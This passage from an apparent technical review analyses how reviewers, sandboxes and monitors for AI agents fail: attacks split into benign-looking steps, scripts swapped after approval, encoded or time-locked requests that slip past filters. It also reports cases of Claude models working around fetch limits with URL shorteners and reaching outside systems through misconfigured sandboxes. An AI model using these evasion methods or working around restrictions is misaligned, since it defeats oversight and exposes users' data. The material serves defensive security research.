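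A fixed rule can close much of this route. According to *web fetch tool*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude can use that tool to fetch only addresses that the user supplied or that came from earlier searches and fetches. The agent in the running example therefore couldn't write the passwords into an address. Anthropic warns that some risk remains. For instance, an attacker's page could offer several links, and the agent's choice among them would reveal a little information. The rule also covers only this tool, so it doesn't restrict a shell command with network access.

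### Harm from combined steps

Sometimes the reviewer sees every step and still misses the harm. Suppose the agent copies the password file into the project folder, apparently as test data. An hour later it publishes the folder to a site that the user often uses. Copying the file sends no data out, and publishing to that site is routine, so a reviewer that judges each step alone could reasonably approve both. Rehberger's attack on auto mode also relied on steps that each looked reasonable alone.

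Reviewing steps one at a time works better when several of them look suspicious. If the reviewer misses step $i$ with probability $m_i$, and the misses are independent, a sequence of $n$ steps gets through with probability

$$m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n.$$

An attack with three steps, each of which the reviewer misses half the time, would get through only 12.5% of the time. Trębacz and colleagues used a related measure in one of their tests of Auto-review, counting a session as caught if the reviewer would refuse at least one of its actions. By that measure, Auto-review caught 96.1% of sessions. An attacker who knows this will build the attack from steps that the reviewer almost always approves, so that every $m_i$ is close to 1.

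A reviewer that sees the whole history can connect the copied password file with the later upload. Auto mode does some of this, since its classifier sees earlier tool calls and is instructed to treat a chain of joined commands as one action.

The amount of reading grows quickly with the length of the session. If the reviewer rereads the full history before each of $n$ actions, it reads $1 + 2 + \cdots + n = n(n+1)/2$ actions in total. For a session of 100 actions, that is 5,050, compared with 100 if it read each action once. Software can avoid much of the repeated computation by reusing earlier results, but the reviewer still has to find connections between steps that may be far apart.

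A longer history is also harder to read. Anthropic suspects this is partly why its classifier did worse when the history included the agent's prose and the tool results. The tool results contain the attacker's text, so the history that best shows how the steps fit together also gives an attacker the most influence.

The history may be incomplete too. If one agent copied the passwords last week and another publishes the folder today, neither session contains both steps. Ordinary software that tracks where data came from, as ARM's graph does, could connect the two steps without relying on a model, but only if the labels stay with the data between sessions.

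### Agents that work around restrictions

An agent may find a way to act where the reviewer can't see, even without an attacker prompting it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behavior on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool.

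The last case shows a general problem with checking web addresses. A shortening service supplies a new address that redirects to the original, so software that examines only the first address can't determine where the request will end up. The software has to check every redirect as well.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Its report can't show how common this behavior is, because, as *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out, it gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic's report does show that a developer shouldn't treat an obscure gap as safe just because outsiders are unlikely to discover it.

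Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches such behavior. The software blocked every case in the report, but those cases were already known, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new workaround.

### Sending everything through a few checkpoints

Supporters of sandboxes have a good reply to most of these problems. If the operating system confines the whole agent, the same limits apply to the file tool, the shell, sub-agents and a project's setup script. The developer can then put a reviewer at the few remaining ways out of the sandbox, as OpenAI does with Auto-review. In Li and colleagues' audit, host sandboxes are among the few defenses that meet all three of Anderson's requirements.

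This works only if the developer sets up the sandbox correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

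Finding the mistake afterwards took a lot of work. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. The runs recorded in that set had also turned out to have internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

Anthropic's sandbox boundary seems to have held up better than its configuration. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports checking recent evaluations run inside its own sandbox software. It found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

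Even when a sandbox is configured correctly, actions inside it go unreviewed. The agent can delete work, add a flaw to the code or write a misleading note for the next session. It may also find secrets there. Li and colleagues showed that under all three products, one process could read another's environment variables, which often contain access keys. When they asked the model to read such a secret, it printed it in all five runs with Codex CLI and four of five with Claude Code. With Gemini CLI, it masked the secret each time.

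The results of the agent's work also have to leave the sandbox eventually. If a developer accepts the agent's code and runs it elsewhere, any harmful code in it runs with the developer's permissions. A channel out of the sandbox that the developer approved for one purpose can also carry other data. Keeping the password file out of the sandbox protects it from every route, but the agent needs the project's source code to do its job, and a permitted upload could contain all of that code.

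## What can change between the check and the action

An attack can succeed even when the reviewer sees every action and judges each one correctly. The file, web page or account that a command refers to may change in the short time between the review and the command's execution. This interval is the check-then-act gap, and security researchers call the fault "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU.

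### The fault in operating systems

A 1976 report by the US National Bureau of Standards, cited by Watson in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, already listed faults of this kind. In the classic case, a program with high privileges checks that a user may read a file, and then opens it. The program uses the file's name both times, but the name can refer to a different file by the second step. If the user replaces the file with a link to someone else's after the check, the program uses its high privileges to open that other file. Wei and Pu, in *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, listed 224 pairs of file operations that might allow such an attack, and found new cases in common programs, including the text editors vi and emacs.

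System call wrappers, which Watson studied in 2007, were the closest precedent for adding a reviewer to an agent. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A wrapper is extra software that intercepts these requests and checks them before the kernel acts, so a developer can add security rules without changing the kernel. Wrappers seem to meet Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, since they run in the kernel's protected memory, intercept the calls and are fairly simple.

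However, some details of a request, such as a file's path, stay in the memory of the program that made it. The wrapper copies them from there to check them, and the kernel later copies them again to act on them, so an attacker's program can change them in between. Watson found at least one such weakness in 16 of the 23 wrappers that came with one toolkit. The others relied on information that the program couldn't change, such as the number identifying the type of request. The same trick also falsified the logs that audits rely on.

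The gap between the check and the action often lasted less than five microseconds in one system and lasted more than 30 in another, but Watson's attacks succeeded every time in both. A language model often needs seconds to reach a verdict, which gives an attacker far more time. But Watson's attacker already had a program running on the machine. An attacker who writes a web page usually doesn't, and has to change something from outside or get the agent to start a program first.

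### A script that changes after approval

Suppose the attacker's page is an installation guide, and the user has asked the agent to set up the project it describes.

1. At 10:00:00, the agent reads the project's setup script, which only installs packages, and proposes the command `sh setup.sh`.
2. At 10:00:05, the reviewer, which has read the same script, approves the command.
3. At 10:00:06, a background process that came with an earlier package replaces the script with one that sends out the password file.
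4. At 10:00:07, the shell opens `setup.sh` and runs the new version.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a definition for web pages that also fits this case. Let $B(a, s)$ be what an action $a$ refers to when the system is in state $s$. If $s_c$ is the state at the time of the check and $s_u$ the state at the time of use, the fault occurs when

$$B(a, s_c) \neq B(a, s_u).$$

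Here $a$ is the command, which never changes. The reviewer correctly judged the script that the command referred to at 10:00:05.

A more accurate reviewer therefore doesn't help. If the attacker can replace the script in time with probability $q$, the attack succeeds with probability $q$ even when the reviewer's miss rate is zero. A reviewer that is more accurate because it reasons for longer could even make things worse, since it leaves more time for the swap. The reviewer could refuse to run any file that might change, but this would block much of a coding agent's ordinary work.

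OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had this fault. Its approvals covered the text of a command but not the contents of the script file it ran. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026), someone could get approval to run a script, rewrite it, and then run the new version under the old approval.

### How often agents have the gap

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first dedicated study of time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) faults in agents built on language models. Its benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, consists of the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong read the correct sequence of calls for each task and found that 56 of them include a call that reads something and a later call that assumes it hasn't changed.

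The researchers tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o as the agent:

- Prompt rewriting rewords the user's request to encourage the agent to check again immediately before acting. It reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring stops the agent when it is about to make a risky pair of calls. GPT-4o had labelled the risky pairs in advance from the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught only 14% of the gaps in the agent's actual plans.
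- Tool fusing joins a risky pair into a single tool, so the agent doesn't stop to think between the two calls. In the Slack tasks, it shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the remaining gaps were about 95% shorter.

The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 of 66 plans that had a gap. It is probably the share that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 plans is about eight, or 12% of the benchmark. If so, the drop to 8% is a difference of about three tasks, and neither figure includes most of the vulnerable runs. The shorter gap is the clearer result, but Watson's attacks worked in microseconds, which suggests that 0.08 seconds may still be enough for an attacker on the same machine. The study had no attacker, so it shows where attacks are possible but not how often they would work.

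Few others have studied the problem. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers in July 2026 and put only two in this category: *Mind the Gap* and the study by Jiang and colleagues.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten popular open-source agents that use a web browser. Such an agent looks at the page, spends several seconds deciding what to do, and then clicks, even if the page has changed in the meantime. In one test, the agent had to buy a plane ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 while the agent was deciding and $700 by the time it clicked. The researchers built nine such cases and added five on real websites, including one with eBay's rotating advertisements.

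Every agent failed at least nine of the 14 cases, and seven failed all of them. The other three passed the five cases in which the page's layout changed, because they select a button in the page's code, whereas an agent that clicks at a position on the screen hits whatever has moved there. Selecting the button in the code didn't help when the button stayed the same but the price changed. Some of the failures were fairly harmless, such as reporting a share price that was a few seconds old or missing the deadline for a one-time login code.

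The researchers then added an ordinary software check to one of the agents. It records changes to the page while the agent is deciding, and cancels the click if there were any. With the check, none of the 14 cases succeeded in any of its ten runs. Telling the agent to watch for changes to the page made no measurable difference.

A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the software's check and the click. Suppose the agent's thinking time is equally likely to be anything from $a$ to $b$ seconds and the remaining gap lasts $w$ seconds. An attacker who picks the best moment to change the page then hits the gap with probability

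$$\frac{w}{b-a}.$$

With thinking times of 10 to 15 seconds, that is 2.6%. In real trials, the attacker succeeded twice in 1,000 attempts with one strategy and three times in 1,000 with the other. An attack on one particular user is therefore unreliable, but an attack from a page that thousands of agents visit would still succeed against a few of them.

Jiang and colleagues found that the check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, but they don't report how many tasks the agent still completed. That number matters because many pages change constantly for harmless reasons. On a page of live share prices, for example, an agent that stops at every change would be safe but might never finish its task.

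### Approvals that outlast what was approved

The gap can also last for months. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, lets a project define extra tools in a configuration file, using a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Cursor asked the user to approve each tool once, but Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor remembered only the tool's name. Someone with write access to a shared project could add a harmless tool, wait for a colleague to approve it, and later change the command it ran. Cursor would then run the new command every time the colleague opened the project, without asking for approval again.

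The researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Any change to the configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) rates the severity at 7.2 out of 10. But the configuration may name a program stored elsewhere, and someone could update that program without changing the configuration.

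Rashidi attributes the weaknesses in the surveyed papers to four root causes, one of which is authorisation that software checks once and then trusts indefinitely. For example, a permission may stay valid after the subtask that needed it has ended, or a plugin may keep its approval after it changes. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this danger in remembering the result of an earlier check.

### Effects that begin before the check ends

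Sometimes the software acts before the check is finished. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a newly opened project, and Rashidi describes two flaws in this step, both since fixed. In one, Claude Code could run the project's code before the user answered. In the other, a malicious project could send out data, including the user's Anthropic access keys, before the user confirmed trust.

Chatbots do something similar on purpose when they stream a reply, showing each word before the reviewer has read the whole. The software can reduce the problem by showing the text with a delay. Suppose the reviewer stops the reply $d$ words after a harmful passage begins, and the software always holds back the latest $k$ words. The user then sees

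$$\max(0,\ d-k)$$

words of the passage. If $d$ is 100 and $k$ is 30, the user sees 70 words. Holding back all 100 would hide the whole passage, but if the model writes 20 words a second, each word would appear five seconds late.

Seventy words of a long set of weapon-making instructions may be of little use, but a single word can reveal a password. An adaptive attacker can also increase $d$ by getting the model to write a reply that looks harmless until near the end. Against such an attacker, the only safe delay is the full length of the reply, which Phute and colleagues' original design imposed. Streaming is riskier still if the program that displays the text acts on it. In an attack like EchoLeak, the data could be sent out as soon as the image's address was complete.

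### Tying approval to the content

The most direct remedy for a changed script is to approve its contents as well as its name. The software calculates a fingerprint of the file at approval, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes, and checks it again before running the command. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the same idea to payments in a browser. The software records the recipient and amount that the user approved and compares them with the payment request before it leaves the browser. If they differ, it cancels the payment, regardless of when or how the page changed them.

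This only works if the software knows which contents matter. OpenClaw's first fix, on 7 March 2026, covered shell scripts and a few other kinds. A day later, its maintainers found two more script-running programs that the fix had missed, and GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes others that remained uncovered after that. OpenClaw now refuses to run such a command under an approval unless it can tie the approval to exactly one file. This fail-safe default is sensible, but the approved file may still load a second file or download something when it runs.

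If the software checks the fingerprint and then opens the file by name again, the file can also change in the short time between the two steps. The software can prevent this by making a private copy that the agent can't change, giving that copy to the reviewer, and running the same copy. Watson described a wrapper system that worked this way, with the wrapper and the kernel both reading from a protected copy. The copying made that system considerably slower, but the delay would matter less for an agent, whose model already takes seconds over each step. A copy can't stop things outside the machine from changing, such as a price or an account balance.

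Strict comparison also stops harmless work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to put a validated dataset into use. A routine audit note and a failed validation both give the dataset a new version number, so a version check blocks the agent in both cases. A check on whether the dataset is still eligible blocks the agent only after the failed validation. For the eligibility check, though, the developer has to know which facts make the action safe and write them down as a rule.

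An approval can also go out of date even if the thing it covers hasn't changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) considers a case where someone approves an action on a support ticket and a newer approval then replaces that one, while the ticket stays the same. Checking only the ticket would not detect the replacement. The paper's remedy is to check the approval and make the change in a single step.

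### Checking and acting in one step

Operating systems have long offered operations that leave no time between the check and the action. A program can open a file once, check it, and keep using that open file, so renaming or replacing the original has no effect. Databases can similarly make a change only if a condition holds at the moment of writing.

A language model can't take part in such a step, because the file or database would have to stay locked for the seconds the model needs to reach a verdict. The model can approve the action in advance, but ordinary code has to perform the final check, so the condition has to be one that code can test, such as "the price is at most $600" rather than "this is what the user would want."

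Browsers don't yet let agents check a condition and act on it in a single step. Jiang and colleagues propose that an agent could submit a click together with a condition, which the browser would test as it performed the click, or that the browser could briefly freeze part of the page. Lilienthal and Hong's fused tools come close to a single step, but the agent no longer interprets the result of the first call before making the second, so neither the agent nor a reviewer can change course based on that result.

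### Approval certificates

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) combines several of these checks for agents that manage cloud services. A separate approval system, which may include language models, evaluates the proposed change and signs a certificate. The certificate specifies the exact operation, its target and its settings, along with the state of the system at approval, an expiry time and a single-use number.

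The agent has no credentials to change anything itself. It gives the certificate to the broker, which is ordinary software. The broker checks that the request matches the certificate, that nobody has withdrawn the approval, and that the relevant parts of the live system haven't changed too much. It obtains short-lived credentials and makes the change only if all three checks pass. Suppose the approval system allows an agent to open a firewall port to one part of a company's network, and someone shuts down that part before the agent acts. The broker refuses the request, even though the certificate is genuine.

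The table shows median times in milliseconds for two kinds of change, one on Kubernetes (software that manages groups of servers) and one on AWS (Amazon's cloud service).

| | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Change without the broker | 12.5 | 85.0 |
| Time added by the broker | 28.2 | 136.9 |
| Part of this spent checking the live system | 12.1 | 85.3 |

These delays are small next to the time a model takes to propose a change. He and Yu also injected nine kinds of fault, such as a reused certificate or a change to the live system, 1,000 times each, and the broker blocked all of them. The broker was built to check for each of these faults, so the result shows that the checks work as designed but is little evidence about attacks the designers didn't think of. In a simulation, the broker's strictest setting rejected 4.2% of requests because something had changed in the background, whether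 or not the change mattered.

Some of the gap remains. Cloud services can take time to report their own changes, so the broker may compare the certificate with an outdated state. The broker also obtains its credentials after the check, which on AWS typically takes another 47 milliseconds. Withdrawing an approval took up to 5.2 seconds to take effect. The broker doesn't judge whether an approved change is a good idea, so if an attacker misleads the approval system into approving a harmful change, the broker will carry it out.

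### Holding effects until the decision

The software can run the agent on a copy of the world and decide later which effects become real, instead of shortening the gap between the check and the action. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system of this kind. The agent runs unmodified in a small virtual machine, and all its file changes and network requests pass through a monitor outside. Fixed rules release or refuse some effects at once. The monitor holds the others while the agent continues, and a language model or a person reviews them later.

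Suppose the attacker's page gets the agent to add a script that will run whenever the user saves a version of the project. Many legitimate projects have such scripts, so a reviewer that had to decide at once would have little evidence to judge this one by. Kairos puts the script only in a temporary copy of the project. When the agent saves a version, the script runs there and tries to send out a secret key. The rules block the request, which gives the reviewer good evidence for discarding the script before it reaches the real project.

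This also removes much of the gap between check and action for files, because the monitor already holds the changes it will apply and doesn't have to fetch them again by name.

With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as without a defense. When Hempel and colleagues refused every uncertain effect instead of holding it, attack success was about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks.

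Each file operation took about 1.9 milliseconds longer, and each network request about 1.15 milliseconds longer. The reviewer increased the token count by 17.7% in ordinary use and by 33.6% under attack. Holding effects was more disruptive in long tasks, because later steps often depended on an effect that hadn't happened yet. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, the agent kept 90% of its usual performance when it had to work past one held effect, and 62% when it had to work past two or more.

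These attack tests used prompt injections and simulated tools, and Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once. The results are good evidence for postponing decisions, but they don't test an attacker who tries to exploit the timing, or the virtual machine. The reviewer also reads untrusted text. When an adaptive attacker rewrote its injections against Kairos, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defense. The successful attacks involved tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document.

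### Effects that can't be held or reversed

Whether software can hold an effect depends mainly on whether the agent needs a real response to continue. Hempel and colleagues' system can hold a request to send a message if the agent only needs confirmation that it was sent, because the monitor can supply a stand-in reply. It can't do this when the agent fetches a web page, since the agent needs the real contents, so the reviewer has to decide before the request leaves, using the evidence available then.

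| Effect | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a project file | The software can keep the change in a copy | The user can usually restore an earlier version |
| Sending an email | The software can hold it if the agent needs no answer | The sender can't reliably recall it |
| Fetching a web page | The reviewer must decide before the request leaves | Any data in the address has reached the other server |
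| Showing text to the user | The software can hold it, but the user waits | The user has read it |
| Submitting a one-time code | The software can hold it only until the code expires | The login has taken place |

Kairos doesn't hold the agent's text replies to the user, because Hempel and colleagues exclude harm from text alone. Another limit is that waiting can make a legitimate action fail, as with the one-time code.

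Even a reversible effect can have consequences that can't be undone. If a changed file starts an automatic process that publishes a package, restoring the file doesn't remove the package from the computers that have installed it. In the running example, deleting the malicious script after it has run doesn't make the stolen passwords secret again, so the user has to change all of them.

The agent's memory is also hard to reverse. When Kairos discards an effect, the agent's conversation may still contain the stand-in reply reporting that the effect took place. The monitor therefore tells the agent what it has refused, and relies on the model to account for this in its next steps.

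## What can be proved about a reviewer

Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyze and test completely, and saw no basis for certifying a system unless its testers could show that the monitor works correctly in every case.

To certify a system, engineers first wrote a formal description of what it had to enforce and proved that description secure. They then showed that the real software matched the description, checking again each time the design became more detailed. A small mechanism made this second step feasible. The result still depended on conditions outside the proof, such as working hardware and reliable identification of users.

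A language model used as a reviewer fails at the first step, because "block harmful commands" is not a formal description, and nobody has written one that covers everything a user might reasonably want from an agent. Without a formal description, even a small reviewer can't be proved correct. The second step fails too, because nobody can determine a model's verdicts by inspecting its weights, and there are too many inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible inputs of just 100 tokens.

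Developers can still verify the ordinary code around the reviewer, for example to show that no command runs without an approval. This doesn't show that the approvals are correct, so developers have to rely on tests for that.

### What a test result supports

Anthropic reported a 17% miss rate for auto mode, which is nine misses in 52 cases. If the cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true miss rates reasonably compatible with the result) would be about 9% to 30%. Four times as many cases with the same miss rate would narrow it to between 13% and 23%.

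A test in which no attack succeeds also leaves a range. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For the 720 failed prompt injections against Claude models with auto mode on, the bound is about 0.4%. But those attempts were 72 scenarios with ten runs each, and ten runs of one scenario may be almost the same test repeated. If $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the test is worth about

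$$\frac{720}{1 + 9\rho}$$

independent attempts. With $\rho = 0.5$, that is 131 attempts and a bound of 2.3%. With $\rho = 1$, only the 72 scenarios count and the bound is about 4%. The test can't show which value of $\rho$ is right, because every run had the same outcome.

By the same formula, a tester would need to run about 30,000 independent attacks without a miss to support the claim that a reviewer misses fewer than one in 10,000.

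All these bounds apply to attacks like the ones in the test. They don't cover an attack that someone designs afterwards. Rehberger's attack on auto mode, for example, was a kind that the 720 attempts didn't represent.

### Which component stopped the attack

A test of a whole system can also credit the reviewer with the generator's own refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the guard's blocks from the model's refusals for guards that check a request before the model receives it. Such a guard returns a fixed refusal message when it blocks a request, so the researchers could count responses with that exact message as the guard's blocks and all other refusals as the model's.

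They tested WildGuard, a guard that reads only text, in front of two open models. The table gives the results per 100 harmful requests.

| What the guard read | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

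The guard received no images, so it had nothing to judge in the first case. It also passed every harmless image in a related test, which confirms that the problem was missing input rather than poor judgment.

The last case can't happen in real use, because a real guard never sees the request behind the disguise. It can happen in a test if the software mistakenly gives the guard the benchmark's original text. Attack success was then 1%, compared with 25–48% when the guard read what the attacker had sent. Zhang and colleagues found that one defense's published code could not represent the difference between the two texts, and neither could four other test programs. For one defense, correcting the mistake reduced the largest measured benefit from 63 percentage points to 3, which was no longer statistically significant.

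The number of harmful requests a guard blocks can overstate how much harm it prevents, because the model might have refused them anyway. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful text requests to Qwen3-VL 8B, but only 3 of them had succeeded without a guard. Pixtral 12B complied with harmful requests much more often. When those requests were in images, a guard that could read images cut the attack success rate on Pixtral from 60% to 2%, while text-only guards left the rate at about 60%. A developer therefore needs to run the same attacks without the guard to measure what it contributes.

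This comparison is easier for post-hoc review, because the reviewer decides after the generator has answered. A tester can save the answers, set aside the refusals, and credit the reviewer only with the harmful answers it blocks.

### Limits on judging a text by its meaning

Testing can't rule out attacks that nobody has tried. Two theoretical papers go further and argue that some attacks would get past any filter.

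*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result. If some programs have a certain behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Therefore, no reviewer can sort all possible programs into malicious and harmless ones. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. It also doesn't rule out a cautious reviewer that refuses every program it can't analyse. Such a reviewer could avoid approving anything malicious, but it would also block some harmless programs.

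Their main theorem covers outputs of limited length and makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its output, such as a cipher, if the user describes it.
- A forbidden text remains forbidden after the transformation if the recipient knows how to reverse it.
- The reviewer reads only the output and doesn't know which transformations the recipient can reverse.

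Under these assumptions, the reviewer must allow every text or none. Suppose it allows some texts and forbids others. A user could agree with the model that a particular allowed text stands for a particular forbidden one. The user could then recover the forbidden text from the allowed one, so the reviewer should have blocked both. The same argument works for any allowed text, so a reviewer that forbids one text must forbid them all.

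The theorem assumes that the reviewer doesn't see the request. A reviewer that does may notice an instruction to encode the answer, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't apply to it, although the problem with judging programs remains. They also leave out filters that read the model's internal state. The theorem requires the reviewer to be right about every text, and it treats a text as forbidden if it could encode a forbidden one, however unlikely that is. It therefore doesn't rule out a reviewer that catches most attacks.

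In the running example, an agent could encode the passwords in a web address that looks like any other long address, and a reviewer might not recognise them. A rule that allows only addresses supplied by the user would still block this one, because the rule doesn't depend on what the address means.

Even if strict rules about form limit a model to two fixed answers, a user could in principle extract a forbidden text one bit at a time over many separate conversations. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 conversations, which a provider that monitors accounts might well notice. A more practical attacker asks for several harmless parts and assembles them, but has to know how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should rely on access controls and user monitoring for security, though they accept that learned filters make attacks harder.

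### Hiding harm with cryptography

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their results on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. One kind asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square $r$ about $t$ times in sequence, and that extra computers don't help. The puzzle's creator knows the primes, so they can first reduce the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$ and get the answer quickly.

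The paper's main theorem says that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is an attacker and a specially built model for which no prompt filter much faster than the model can tell the attacker's prompts from the innocent ones. The attacker locks a harmful request with a puzzle and hides the locked request in the random choices that produce an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter doesn't.

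This theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter has much less computing time than the model. A second copy of the model has as much time as the first, so the theorem doesn't rule out using one as the filter. Ball and colleagues reply that a filter as powerful as the model raises the question of how to make the filter itself trustworthy. They also prove versions without the limit on the filter's computing time, using more ordinary cryptography, but these assume that the model has a secret key and cooperates with the attackers.

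A separate theorem covers filters that read outputs, so it bears more directly on post-hoc review. For any model, there is another model and a definition of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In the proof, a message is hidden in the output behind a puzzle, and the output is defined as harmful because of that message. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the definition while the system is in use. The researchers think of this as harm that becomes apparent only later, as when a complicated business plan turns out to exclude certain customers.

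These theorems show that such models and definitions of harm can exist, but not that any current model behaves this way, and they give no miss rate for a real reviewer. Ball and colleagues accept that their constructed model may be contrived, and point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They argue that contrived weaknesses still deserve attention, because a weakness that people had dismissed as a theoretical edge case led to the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

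Their proofs support the claim that no filter without access to a model's internals works for every possible model and every definition of harm. That is narrower than their conclusion that such filters can't make a model safe. The results don't cover a reviewer that reads the generator's internal state, as Anthropic's newest classifier does. They also don't limit what ordinary software can prevent, such as a file leaving a sandbox that has no network access.

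### Proofs about external monitors

External monitors such as CaMeL and ARM decide by written rules, so an analyst can try to prove that they follow those rules. Agenra and Tether go further by using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, study permissions that run out, such as permission to send one email. Suppose an agent may delete items A and B once each. Its list has one permission for B, followed by one for A, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. A developer then widens the permission for B to cover either item, which seems more permissive. But if the agent now deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission. It then can't delete B, which is a legitimate task, but can delete A again, which is forbidden.

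Agenra's proofs give conditions under which a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. The researchers wrote 51 test revisions, and the checks certified all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that didn't. The proofs cover the functions that the running monitor uses, but they assume that the monitor handles one call at a time and that outside services return the same results under both policies.

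Agenra relies on several parts that its proofs don't cover: the Python code that connects the agent to the monitor, the developer's description of what each tool does, and any scanners or reviewers. The monitor checks that an approval exists and hasn't already been used, but not that the reviewer was right to give it. If the reviewer were a language model, its judgment would therefore still be unproved.

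A correct monitor can also enforce the wrong rules. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may send Alice a public summary of a private report once. Raising the limit to two preserves all existing work, so the change passes the check, but the agent can now send a second email. If the developer forgets to specify where the text must come from, the agent can send Alice unrelated public text. And if an attacker has changed Alice's address in the company directory, the monitor will follow its rules and let the email go to the attacker.

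*Tether* runs each shell command on a temporary copy of the files, holds back network requests, and records the command's requests to the operating system. It infers simpler actions from this record, such as "copy" and "upload", and checks them against a policy. The files carry labels that move with the data. For example, Tether allows an agent to upload a harmless status report, but if the agent then copies a sensitive inventory into the report and runs the same command again, Tether blocks the upload.

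The proofs cover the policy language. Among other things, they show that a denied action leaves the security labels unchanged and that the order of the policies doesn't affect the verdict. Policy authors can also prove properties of their own rules, such as that the agent can't use the network after reading a sensitive file.

Tether relies on the operating system, the software that records the command's requests, the temporary file system, the network proxy and Lean all working correctly. It also relies on its own inference about what a command did, which was tested on many generated inputs but not proved correct. Recorded requests don't show exactly how a program used its data, so Tether assumes that anything a program reads may end up in whatever it writes afterwards. This causes some false alarms but is meant to avoid missing any movement of data.

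In tests on 344 attack sessions and 1,590 harmless ones from two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope, with false alarm rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. Even if all 344 attacks were in scope, this result would only put the miss rate below about 0.9%. The test is still useful because it covers the inference that the proofs leave out. The scope excluded attacks through untraced services, such as databases and background programs, although Tether can block access to those services altogether. It also excluded attacks that break no rule about where data may go, such as a deliberate flaw in code the user asked for.

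Tether's guarantees depend on the starting labels. If nobody marks the password file in the running example as sensitive, and the default label is "public", a perfectly working Tether will allow the agent to upload it.

### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

Agenra and Tether check an agent's actions against particular rules. In two 2026 papers, Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey proposed general definitions of security against prompt injection, with proofs checked in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

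*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent never obeys instructions in untrusted content. A leak occurs when two runs have the same attacker content but different user data, and the attacker observes a difference between them. An agent has relative security if the reference agent could also reveal every such difference, possibly in response to other attacker content.

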